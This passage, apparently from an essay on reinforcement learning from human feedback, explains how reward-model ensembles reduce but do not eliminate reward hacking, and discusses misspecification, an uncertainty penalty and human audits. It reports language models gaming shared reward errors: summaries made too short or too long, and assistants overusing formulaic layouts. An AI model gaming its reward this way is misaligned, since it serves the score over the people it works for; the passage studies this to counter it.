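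Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked better than those whose members shared one, and both beat single models. Taking the lowest reward in the ensemble, the most pessimistic rule, did worse overall than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation.

No ensemble of reward models eliminated reward hacking. Language models trained to write factual summaries made them too short, and those trained for general summary quality made them too long. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic layouts. For each task, the reward models in an ensemble had all learned from the same data, and they all rewarded these habits.

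A Bayesian is no better protected if every reward model she considers possible shares the error. Her problem is then misspecification, which is how *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes reward hacking. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a penalty that may help, because it is meant to be small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. Such a penalty can lower the score of an odd answer even when all the reward models score it highly, but it also counts against answers that are unusual because they are exceptionally good.

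People can tell these apart by comparing some of the trained model's answers. Like a fresh audit of the winning version, the new comparisons test the reward model on the answers that training selected.
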